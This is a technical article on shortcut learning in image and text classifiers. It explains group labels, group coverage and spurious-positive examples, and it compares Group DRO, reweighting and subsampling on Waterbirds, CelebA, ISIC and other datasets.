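# What data it takes to remove a shortcut from a classifier: group labels, complete group coverage, or a few examples that show the shortcut

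## Shortcuts, groups and the four things a method may demand of the data

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into fixed classes after learning from examples that people have labelled. It takes a shortcut when it relies on a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but may not predict it when the classifier is used. The core feature defines the class and should decide the prediction. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) collects cases from many fields, including pneumonia-diagnosis models that depended on hospital identifiers, image classifiers that picked up a photographer's tag, and a model of product quality in sheet-metal manufacturing that used production speed instead of the applied forces that mattered. Other authors use the terms spurious correlations, confounders or Clever Hans behaviour,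 the last named after a horse that seemed to understand language but was watching its questioners' faces.

Some of these correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do. Others come from the sampling, for example when only the waterbird pictures in a collection carry a photographer's signature. The survey adds that whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. For someone who wants to sort birds by habitat, the background is the core feature and the plumage is spurious. Statistics of the data therefore cannot identify the spurious features alone, and at some point a person has to say which feature the model should ignore.

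Methods for removing shortcuts differ in the data they need. Some require an annotation of the spurious feature on every training image, while others start from a few images that show the feature.

### How standard training ends up with the background

The usual test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They cut birds out of photographs from a species-recognition dataset and pasted them onto new scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, all other species as landbirds. Oceans and natural lakes serve as water backgrounds, bamboo and broadleaf forests as land. In the training data they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, with these counts:

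| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

Sagawa and colleagues give the total and the size of the smallest cell. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists all four counts, which add up to the same total.

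A rule that uses only the background, predicting "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water, classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, which is 95.0%. The other 240 images are the landbirds on water and the waterbirds on land, and the rule's accuracy on both groups is zero.

Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation or ERM, gives a network little reason to do better. It looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples, where the loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. That average splits into one term for each cell of the table:

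$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)\;=\;\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta)$$

Here n_g is the number of images in cell g and L_g is the mean loss on them. For Waterbirds, the weights n_g/n are 0.730 for landbirds on land, 0.220 for waterbirds on water, 0.038 for landbirds on water and 0.012 for waterbirds on land. Once a network has learned to classify by background, nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the last two terms. The network can reduce that loss by learning what a waterbird looks like, but a large network can also reduce it by memorising the 240 images in those two cells.

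Sagawa and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, starting from weights learned on a large general image collection. After one pass through the data, its average test accuracy was 93.8%, but its accuracy on its worst cell was 6.7%, close to the zero that a pure background rule would score. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but it reached only 60.0% on new images from its worst cell. That is still well above zero, so the network had learned something about birds, and a network can rely on a shortcut partly rather than completely.

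It is less certain why networks learn the background first. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives two main reasons: networks tend to learn simple features before complicated ones, and they rely more on the less noisy of two features. A forest that fills most of the picture is plausibly both simpler and less noisy than the shape of a bird's bill. The survey also cites work in which models used the shortcut even though it was not the easier feature to learn, so simplicity cannot be the whole explanation.

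### Groups, and three ways to average them

The cells of the table are groups. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, define them formally. If 𝒴 is the set of classes and 𝒮 the set of values that the spurious feature can take, the groups are all the pairs

$$\mathcal{G}=\mathcal{Y}\times\mathcal{S}$$

and every example belongs to exactly one of them. A minority group is a group in which the usual link between spurious feature and class is broken, and which is therefore rare; Waterbirds has two. For a classifier f, the accuracy on group g is the share of that group's test examples (m_g in number) that f classifies correctly, and two summary scores follow from it:

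$$\mathrm{acc}_g=\frac{1}{m_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\mathrm{acc}_g \qquad \text{average group accuracy}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\mathrm{acc}_g$$

Many papers report a different average beside the worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the Waterbirds test set so that each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, because a test set with 5% minority images would have held too few of them for a reliable estimate. They then weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set to get an average that reflects the training data. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports per-group results for standard training, which show how far the scores can differ for a single network. The last column of the table gives the background rule for comparison, and the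 averages in the lower rows are calculated from the rows above.

| | Share of training data | Standard training | Background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 73.3% | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 72.6% | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Average weighted by training share | | 97.3% | 95.0% |
| Average group accuracy | | 85.4% | 50.0% |
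| Worst-group accuracy | | 72.6% | 0% |

On the weighted average, a network that recognises most waterbirds in a forest scores 2.3 points higher than a rule that recognises none of them. (The 72.6% here is higher than the 60.0% above. Liu and colleagues chose their settings for accuracy on the worst group, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used default settings for that run.) The weighted average leaves out accuracy on any group missing from the training data, because that group's weight is zero. Roder and Schweighofer, who train on such data, report plain accuracy over the test set instead. "Average accuracy" can therefore mean different things in two papers that use the same images.

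### The other datasets

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits used to train classifiers to tell blond hair from other colours, with gender as the spurious feature. Its 162,770 training images include 1,387 of blond men and 22,880 of blond women. The non-blond class is split more evenly, with 71,629 women and 66,874 men, according to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023). In Liu and colleagues' experiments, standard training scored 47.2% on blond men and at least 89% on each of the other three groups. Some of the hair labels are wrong, as *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) points out. LaBonte and colleagues say the same of the bird labels in Waterbirds, where one group has only 56 images and even a few errors matter.

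CivilComments is a dataset of online comments that the classifier must label toxic or non-toxic. The spurious feature is a mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion or a gender. Its link to toxicity is much weaker than the spurious link in Waterbirds. About 16% of the training comments that mention an identity are toxic, against 8% of the rest. Researchers define the groups in two ways. One pairs each class with whether the comment mentions any identity, which gives four groups. The other, which Liu and colleagues use for evaluation, pairs each class with each of eight identities, which gives 16 groups. These groups overlap, since a comment can mention both women and Muslims. Worst-group accuracies from the two versions are not comparable.

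The skin-lesion images come from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), and the task is to separate malignant from benign lesions. In some photographs a coloured patch is stuck to the skin near the lesion. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, retrieved 17,881 benign images, 8,349 of them with a patch, and 2,513 malignant images, none with a patch. (*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) reports 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images, again with no patches in the malignant ones.) Because the group "malignant with patch" was empty, Le and colleagues pasted patches into 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. A network trained in the standard way recognised 65.0% of the malignant lesions with a pasted patch and 64.4% of those without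 one, so the group missing from the training data was not the group with the lowest accuracy. Pasted patches may not affect a network exactly as real ones do.

The same archive has a second shortcut. In a rough count, *Interpretations are useful* (2019) found a ruler or similar measure in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones, and the networks had learned to use it. Groups can be defined only after somebody has named the spurious feature, so an archive with a perfect record of every patch still has no group labels for rulers.

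Waterbirds-100% is a version of Waterbirds in which every training landbird appears on land and every training waterbird on water, without exception. The background therefore predicts every training label as well as the bird does. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) uses it as the harder of its two bird tasks. The validation and test images still include all four groups, as *AIM* (2025) describes, and each kind of bird appears in them about equally often on land and on water. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds, so the four groups differ in size.

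### Four demands on the data

A group label records an example's class and its value of the spurious feature. Papers often describe a method as working without group labels, but that phrase doesn't specify which labels, on which data, or whether all the groups must be present. In *Shortcut Mitigation via Spurious-Positive Samples*, Le, Schlötterer and colleagues (2026) name three common requirements: annotated training data, group-balanced held-out data, and the presence of all groups in training. They judge that these are rarely met in practice and propose working from a small set of examples on which the model relies on the spurious feature. It helps to distinguish four demands on the data when choosing a method.

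Group labels on the training data take the most work to collect. Group DRO (Sagawa et al.) needs them because it minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. For CivilComments, annotators have to read every comment and record each identity it mentions. Somebody also has to identify the spurious feature before annotation starts.

Group labels on held-out data are a separate requirement from group labels on training data. Held-out data are examples kept out of the main training run and used to retrain part of the model, tune settings or select a model. Just Train Twice, the method of Liu and colleagues, trains a second network with extra weight on the images that the first one got wrong. It uses group labels to choose its settings but not in training. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds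 fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. Some papers now report the two requirements separately. The results table of *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) marks whether a method uses group labels from training data, validation data or both. *Change is Hard* (2023) includes a setting with no group labels in either, where the best available criterion for selecting a model is accuracy on the worst class.

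A method that uses only validation labels can also have access to more minority examples than one that uses the whole labelled training set. The Waterbirds validation set has 599 minority images (466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on land), while the much larger training set has 240. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the validation set to keep tuning stable, and warn that a validation set in ordinary use would be as skewed as the training data.

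Group coverage depends on which images exist, so annotation cannot supply a missing group. Roder and Schweighofer trained several methods on Waterbirds with and without its 240 minority images. With them, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.2%, compared with 74.9% for standard training. Without them, it reached 27.6%, no better than the 33.4% of standard training. Group DRO still had its group labels in that case, but it can only raise the weight of groups that have examples. Coverage may also differ between parts of a dataset. In *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, the versions of the data with 99% and 100% correlation keep a correlation of 95% in the portion set aside for retraining the last layer, so a method tested there on "100%" data has still seen minority examples.

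Labels and coverage can occur in any combination:

| | Every group present in training | A group missing from training |
|---|---|---|
| Training data have group labels | Waterbirds as released | Waterbirds-100%; ISIC once somebody has marked the patches |
| Training data have no group labels | CelebA with the gender annotation withheld | ISIC before anybody has marked the patches |

A spurious-positive example contains the spurious feature. Under a stricter definition, the model must also rely on the feature in that example. Such examples are available in all four cells of the table because the majority groups contain them. The ISIC data have 8,349 benign lesions with a patch and no malignant lesions with one. Anyone who knows what to look for can pick out a dozen patched benign lesions in a few minutes. Checking that the model relies on the patch takes more work, but it does not require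 a minority example either.

Some methods that start from examples of a feature also need contrasting examples without it. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for editing the internal representations of image models, looks for a direction in the representation that stands for "land background". Randomly sampling images with and without land produced directions that corresponded to the bird instead. *SwordBench* fixed this by comparing landbirds on land with landbirds on water, which are a minority group. Comparing benign skin lesions with and without patches requires no minority group, because 9,532 benign lesions have no patch. In Waterbirds-100%, the landbird comparison is impossible because every landbird in the training data stands on land.

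## Counting which groups the data contain, and why some are missing or unlabelled

The methods that can work on a dataset depend on the cells of its group table, so the first step is to draw up that table. It has a row for each class and a column for each value of one suspected spurious feature, and each cell holds the number of examples in that group. The training, validation and test data need separate counts, because a group missing from one may exist in another. Each cell then gets one of four marks.

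| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Well filled | Enough examples to train on and to measure accuracy | 3,498 landbirds on land in Waterbirds |
| Thin | Some examples, but so few that a network can memorise them | 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds |
| Empty | No examples | Malignant lesions with a patch in Le and colleagues' ISIC images |
| Unknown | Nobody has recorded the feature | Rulers in ISIC |

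How many examples each group needs depends on the dataset. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) tested Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer on equally many examples from each group. With 25 labelled images per group, the method lowered a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on skin lesions from 33.5% to 20.6%. With 200 per group, it raised that accuracy from 33.5% to 73.0%. On Waterbirds, 25 images per group were enough to raise worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 78.4%.

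Labelling a random sample from each class gives a first estimate of a group's size without annotating the whole dataset, but it can't easily show that a group is empty. If none of 300 randomly chosen malignant lesions has a patch, up to about two dozen of the 2,513 could still have one, at the usual 95% confidence. Reported figures for the same archive can also differ. Unlike Le and colleagues, Ahsan and colleagues report patches on 0.5% of the malignant images and 50% of the benign ones, which would make the group of malignant images with patches small but not empty.

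### Four filled cells, and three

When all four groups have examples, weights can cancel the correlation. If each Waterbirds training image gets a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land, and the weighted accuracy of the background rule drops from 95% to 50%. However, the 56 images of waterbirds on land then carry a quarter of the total weight, including any that are mislabelled.

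Reweighting cannot make up for an empty group, such as malignant lesions with a patch in ISIC. The other three groups are still useful, because among images without a patch, only the lesion itself separates benign from malignant. But two rules fit these data equally well. One uses the lesion in every image, and the other uses it only when there is no patch and otherwise predicts "benign".

A simple classifier shows which way training pushes. Let it compute a score z = h(x) − v·s, where h(x) depends on the lesion, s is 1 if there is a patch and 0 otherwise, and v is the weight on the patch. It predicts "malignant" when z is positive. With the usual logistic loss L, and σ for the logistic function, the derivative with respect to v is

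$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{\text{malignant, patch}}\sigma(-z_i)\;-\sum_{\text{benign, patch}}\sigma(z_i)\Big)$$

The first sum is empty, so the derivative is negative for every v, and gradient descent keeps raising the weight on the patch. A single malignant lesion with a patch would eventually stop the increase, because its term approaches 1 as v grows while the benign terms approach 0. Even without one, the increase slows once the classifier scores the patched benign lesions as clearly benign. This slowing may partly explain why Le and colleagues' network did no worse on malignant lesions with a pasted patch than on those without.

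Leaving out all the patched lesions would remove the correlation, but also every example from which a network could learn to ignore a patch.

### Two empty cells, where feature and class coincide

Waterbirds-100% has no examples from either minority group, so each background occurs with only one class. Some definitions of spurious correlation exclude this case. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe a spurious correlation as a one-to-many mapping, in which the same background occurs with more than one class. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues that a correlation of exactly one can be spurious too. This is right, because the strength of a correlation doesn't determine whether somebody wants the classifier to use it.

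A linear classifier with two features is enough to prove that the labels cannot settle the matter. Let the label y be +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The first feature measures the plumage and the second the background. Since both always agree with the label, every training example has the form

$$x=(a\,y,\;b\,y),\qquad a,b>0$$

where a and b are the sizes of the two features. The classifier predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. How well it fits an example depends on the margin, which is the score multiplied by the true label:

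$$y\,(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)=a\,w_1+b\,w_2$$

This number is the same for every training example, so any two pairs of weights with the same value m = aw₁ + bw₂ have exactly the same training loss. Two such pairs are (m/a, 0), which uses only the plumage, and (0, m/b), which uses only the background. On a waterbird in a forest, x = (a, −b), the first gives the score m and the second −m, so only one of them classifies it correctly. Adding more training examples of the same kind doesn't help distinguish the two pairs, because the loss on each example depends only on m.

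In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) gives a version that covers every classifier, linear or not. Suppose two people use the same training set, one to sort birds by species and the other to sort them by habitat. Both care about the images where plumage and background disagree, (a, −b) and (−a, b), but they give each of these images opposite labels, so any prediction is right for exactly one person. If both kinds of image are equally common, the classifier's accuracies for the two people on these images add up to 100%, so at least one accuracy is 50% or less.

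If gradient descent starts with both weights at zero, each step changes them in proportion to (a, b), the sizes of the plumage and background features in the input. The final margin on the conflicting images is then proportional to a² − b². The classifier therefore relies on whichever feature is larger, and if that is the background, it gets every conflicting image wrong. The sizes of the features have nothing to do with the classifier's purpose, so information about which one to use has to come from outside the labelled images, for example from a person who says the background is irrelevant or from new images in which the background doesn't match the plumage.

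### The same difficulty with every cell filled

Having examples from every group does not remove the difficulty if nobody has said which feature is spurious. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove this for data pooled from several environments, which are sources or conditions of data collection, such as hospitals or years. The strength of the spurious link may differ between environments, while the link between the core feature and the label stays the same.

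Their example has two binary features, X₁ and X₂, and two environments of equal size. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label, for two ways the data might have been generated.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ is the core feature: X₁ agrees | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| X₁ is the core feature: X₂ agrees | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| X₂ is the core feature: X₁ agrees | 80% | 70% | 75% |
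| X₂ is the core feature: X₂ agrees | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The two cases have the same joint probabilities in the pooled data. Both features agree with the label in 63.75% of examples, only X₁ in 11.25%, only X₂ in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Every combination of class and feature occurs, yet no algorithm that receives only inputs and labels can tell the cases apart. If the environments are marked, the core feature can be identified because it agrees with the label equally often in each one. The general theorem shows that whenever the spurious features are related to the label in the pooled data, some other division into core and spurious features generates the same distribution. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) proves a similar result for graphs such as molecules.

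Lin and colleagues then built both cases from coloured handwritten digits. The core feature is the digit's shape in one dataset and its colour in the other. The spurious feature matches the label in only 10% of the test images.

| Method | Environments given? | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
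| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Standard training on the core feature alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduces EIIL, which aims to do this without being given the environments. EIIL uses an already trained network to divide the data into artificial environments that violate this requirement as strongly as possible, then trains a second network for invariance across them. This works if the first network relies on the spurious feature. When colour is the core feature, the first network still relies on it, and EIIL trains the second network to ignore it.

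Lin and colleagues point out that Just Train Twice relies on the same assumption, because it treats the first network's mistakes as minority examples. Despite the theorem, such methods succeed when a network learns the shortcut first, which is often the case, but somebody has to know that from a source other than the training data.

### Side information, and when it is enough

Environment labels are one way out, and Lin and colleagues show that weaker information can also suffice. Their method takes an additional variable Z, recorded with each example, and learns a function ρ that divides the examples into environments according to Z. Let H(Y | X) stand for the uncertainty about the label that remains once X is known. Z then has to meet two conditions:

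$$H(Y\mid X_{\text{core}},\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_{\text{core}})\quad\text{for every }\rho$$

$$H(Y\mid X_{\text{spur}})-H(Y\mid X_{\text{spur}},\rho(Z))\ge C>0\quad\text{for some }\rho$$

The first condition is that Z adds no information about the label once the core features are known. The second is that, for each spurious feature, Z divides the data into parts between which the feature's link with the label varies. Given some further assumptions, the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for the method to work. Neither the label itself nor an arbitrary number assigned to each example can serve as Z, and EIIL in effect uses such a number.

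Time, place and other metadata are natural candidates for Z, but each needs checking. In classifying land cover from satellite data, with Africa kept for testing, standard training reached 58.3%. Using latitude and longitude as Z raised this to 66.1%, while climate variables gave only 62.5%. Lin and colleagues explain the difference by the first condition, since climate helps predict what grows in a place. EIIL reached 64.8% without any side information, so its assumption happened to hold here.

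One CelebA experiment trained networks to recognise smiling in data where smiling correlated with gender, and withheld the gender annotation. Worst-case accuracy was 47.6% both with standard training and with one other attribute as side information. It rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven, including youth and eyeglasses. Invariant risk minimisation with the gender annotation reached 75.0%. The seven attributes are annotations too, so using them saves labelling work only where such annotations already exist.

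The second condition fails in Waterbirds-100%, whatever Z is. The background determines the label, so H(Y | X_spur) is already zero and dividing the data by Z cannot lower it. For example, recording who took each picture would not help if every photographer had photographed landbirds only on land.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for data with environment labels. In its linear model, if the link between spurious features and label is the same in all environments, no amount of data is enough to identify the core features. If the environments differ in enough directions to expose every spurious feature, the necessary sample size grows with 1/γ², where γ measures the difference, so halving γ quadruples the data needed. On artificial data, the algorithm found 20% of the core features when γ was 0.1 and all of them when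 γ was 0.6.

Their evidence from photographs is weaker because the "high diversity" versions of Waterbirds and CelebA also have a much weaker spurious correlation. Standard training also did better on these versions, with worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rising from 68% to 84%.

The result suggests a check for data from several sites. A researcher can make a group table for each site, compute the correlation between feature and label in each table, and subtract the smallest correlation from the largest. If the difference is small, Zhou and colleagues advise looking for a different kind of site before collecting more data from the current ones.

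### Why cells are empty or unlabelled

Often nobody knows which feature is spurious until a trained network fails. Ahsan and colleagues describe a classifier for bone fractures in CT scans that used safety blankets as a sign of fracture, because patients staying in the hospital received them. Someone listing features to annotate before training would probably not have included blankets.

Even after the feature has been identified, labelling it may need experts. Almost anyone can see a coloured patch, but Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite cancer classifiers that relied on staining patterns specific to a scanner or laboratory, and a layperson can't reliably sort tissue slides by those. Delzer and Bender consider manual annotation often infeasible and tried Spectral Relevance Analysis instead. This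 method maps the regions of each image that influenced the prediction, then groups similar maps so that a person can label whole clusters at once. It worked poorly on complex features and on very small groups, which are the groups whose labels matter most.

A group may be missing because its combination of class and shortcut is rare. At the rate that Ahsan and colleagues report, one malignant lesion in 200 has a patch. Collecting 100 such images would therefore require about 20,000 malignant lesions, eight times as many as Le and colleagues retrieved from the archive. If the correlation between class and shortcut exists in the world, as with waterbirds on water, further random sampling reproduces it, and only a deliberate search for the rare combination will supply enough examples. If the correlation comes from how the data were sampled, a second source may supply them without any special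 effort.

Collecting data from only a few sites is a common cause of the second kind. For example, hospital identifiers misled pneumonia classifiers. Ye and colleagues describe these identifiers as metal tokens visible in the chest X-ray, and according to Delzer and Bender they correlated with how common pneumonia was in each hospital. If one hospital contributes mostly pneumonia cases and another mostly healthy patients, two of the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis have few examples, and more scans from the same two hospitals would not change the proportions. A third hospital with a different mix of patients would help more, but medical images are costly to obtain, and differences in equipment and protocol between hospitals may introduce new spurious features. The validation data usually have the same shortage, which makes it hard to choose settings and models.

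### Several shortcuts at once

So far each table has had one spurious feature. With several, the number of groups is the number of classes multiplied by the number of values of every feature:

$$|\mathcal{G}|=|\mathcal{Y}|\cdot|\mathcal{S}_1|\cdot|\mathcal{S}_2|\cdots|\mathcal{S}_k|$$

Two classes and four binary features make 2 × 2⁴ = 32 groups, 16 in each class. Alavi built such a dataset from photographs of cats and dogs, with 4,000 training images per class. He added a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating, each of which agrees with the label 95% of the time, independently of the others. A group in which r of the four features disagree with the label is expected to contain 4,000 × 0.95^(4−r) × 0.05^r images.

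| Features reversed | Groups per class | Expected images in each group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3,258 |
| One | 4 | 171 |
| Two | 6 | 9 |
| Three | 4 | 0.48 |
| All four | 1 | 0.025 |

A class would need 160,000 images to contain, on average, one with all four features reversed. With only two such features, 4,000 images would contain an average of 10 with both reversed.

A table for a single feature does not show any of this. A table for the patch alone looks well filled, because each class has about 200 images with the patch reversed, but in 171 of them the tint, border and grating all still agree with the label. Giving extra weight to these 200 images makes the patch useless as a predictor and leaves the other three features almost as useful as before.

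In Alavi's experiment, standard training scored 99.2% on test images from the same distribution as the training data and 0.0% on the worst group. The animal alone supports an accuracy of about 73%, which is roughly the most any method could reach. Group DRO, with all group labels, reached 34.4%, Deep Feature Reweighting 43.6% and Just Train Twice 0.2%. Alavi attributes the failures to the nearly empty groups. Deep Feature Reweighting probably also failed because his network, trained from scratch on these images, had hardly learned to represent the animal, and retraining the last layer cannot add features the network lacks.

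The calculation assumes that the features vary independently, which real ones may not. If one clinic uses both patches and rulers and another uses neither, images with both features reversed are more common than calculated, while images with only one reversed may be missing. The combinations therefore have to be counted directly, because separate counts for each feature do not determine the full table. Editing images can create the missing combinations, but the result then depends on edit coverage, meaning which shortcuts the edits randomise. Removing one shortcut can also increase the errors caused by another, which is known as the Whac-a-Mole effect.

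## Training when every group is present and labelled

If every group has examples and every example has a group label, training can directly target worst-group accuracy. Three approaches from 2019 to 2022 do this: Group DRO, balancing the groups by subsampling or reweighting, and Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). Papers from 2026 by Alavi, Ahsan and colleagues, and Roder and Schweighofer still use Group DRO or DFR as a baseline.

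### Group DRO

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the size-weighted average of standard training with the largest group loss:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\;L_g(\theta)$$

L_g(θ) is again the mean loss on the training examples of group g. Group size no longer appears in the objective, so the 56 waterbirds on land can matter as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

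An earlier algorithm for this problem picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They give each group a weight q_g instead, with the weights adding up to one, and rewrite the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{g}q_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

The solution is the same, because the sum is largest when all the weight lies on the worst group. At each step the algorithm picks a group g at random, draws an example (x, y) from it and makes two updates:

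$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\,e^{\,\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;x,y)}\qquad\text{(then divide all the weights by their sum)}$$

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\,\nabla\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

Here η_q and η_θ are step sizes. A group's weight grows faster when its loss is higher, and the network then takes an ordinary gradient step scaled by that weight. Suppose η_q is 0.1, all four Waterbirds groups start with a weight of 0.25, and the losses stay at 0.1 for both majority groups, 1 for landbirds on water and 2 for waterbirds on land. After ten examples from each group, the weights are 0.09, 0.09, 0.22 and 0.60. Most of each pass's learning now comes from waterbirds on land, and this continues until their loss has stayed below another group's for long enough to reverse the weights.

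Group DRO needs a group label on every training example, and in practice on the validation data too, to choose settings. It can still help when the labels are somewhat wrong. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender annotation with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, making 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for standard training.

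If a group has no examples, the algorithm can't compute a loss to weight or a gradient for that group. This is consistent with the algorithm's failure in Roder and Schweighofer's test without minority images.

### Why large networks also need strong regularisation

A large network can fit every training image, including the minority ones. The average loss and the highest group loss are then both close to zero, so a network that is optimal for standard training is also optimal for Group DRO. Both losses are this low whether the network has memorised the minority images or learned to recognise the birds.

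Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with regularisation strong enough to stop the network from fitting every training example. In one version, they used an ℓ2 penalty, which adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss to discourage large parameters, and raised λ from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds. In another, they used early stopping, ending training after a single pass through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

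| | Standard training: training images | Standard training: new images | Group DRO: training images | Group DRO: new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, 300 passes | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 76.9% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| One pass | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

On CelebA with the usual settings, Group DRO and standard training both scored 41.1%. With a strong regularisation penalty, Group DRO reached 86.7%, while standard training fell to 37.8%. Regularisation alone makes the shortcut worse because the network can no longer fit every example, and under standard training it fails to fit the rare ones. Adding Group DRO changes which examples the network fails to fit.

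The right kind of regularisation depends on the dataset. In MultiNLI, the classifier decides whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are the spurious feature because they often appear in contradictions. A stronger ℓ2 penalty did not help on this dataset, but stopping after 3 passes through the training data instead of 20 raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

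Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalise less well. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test images in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding a term that depends on the group's size n_g:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\Big\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}$$

With C = 2, the value that worked best on the validation data, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore has to push the small group's loss lower before it moves on to another group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy, weighted by training share, fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 1.1 points. The correction cannot help an empty group, because the term, though infinite, has no gradient.

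### Subsampling and reweighting

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked whether something simpler would do as well. Their subsampling method keeps the whole smallest group, discards random examples from the others until all have the same size, and trains in the standard way on the rest. The size of the balanced set is

$$|\mathcal{D}_{\text{balanced}}|=|\mathcal{G}|\cdot\min_{g}n_g$$

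For Waterbirds this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 training images, or 4.7%. The method discards 3,442 landbirds on land, 1,001 waterbirds on water, and 128 of the 184 landbirds on water, even though landbirds on water are also minority examples. In the remaining images the background is uncorrelated with the class.

If a group is empty, the smallest group size is zero, so the balanced set has no images. Balancing only the non-empty groups gives a usable set but leaves the shortcut in place, as with the ISIC patches.

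Reweighting keeps all the images but changes how often training draws them. Each draw picks a group with equal probability, then an image from that group. In one pass of 4,795 draws, each waterbird on land is drawn about 21 times, while about 71% of the landbirds on land are never drawn. Training of the best reweighted network on Waterbirds stopped after three passes, by which point it would have drawn about 64% of the landbirds on land at least once. Idrissi and colleagues point out that this makes reweighting with early stopping similar to subsampling.

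For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and chose among the results by worst-group accuracy on the validation data. In the table below, the balanced-set sizes are calculated from the group counts, and the other rows are worst-group accuracies.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of balanced set | 224 (4.7%) | 5,548 (3.4%) | 9,126 (4.4%) | 50,924 (18.9%) |
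| Standard training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

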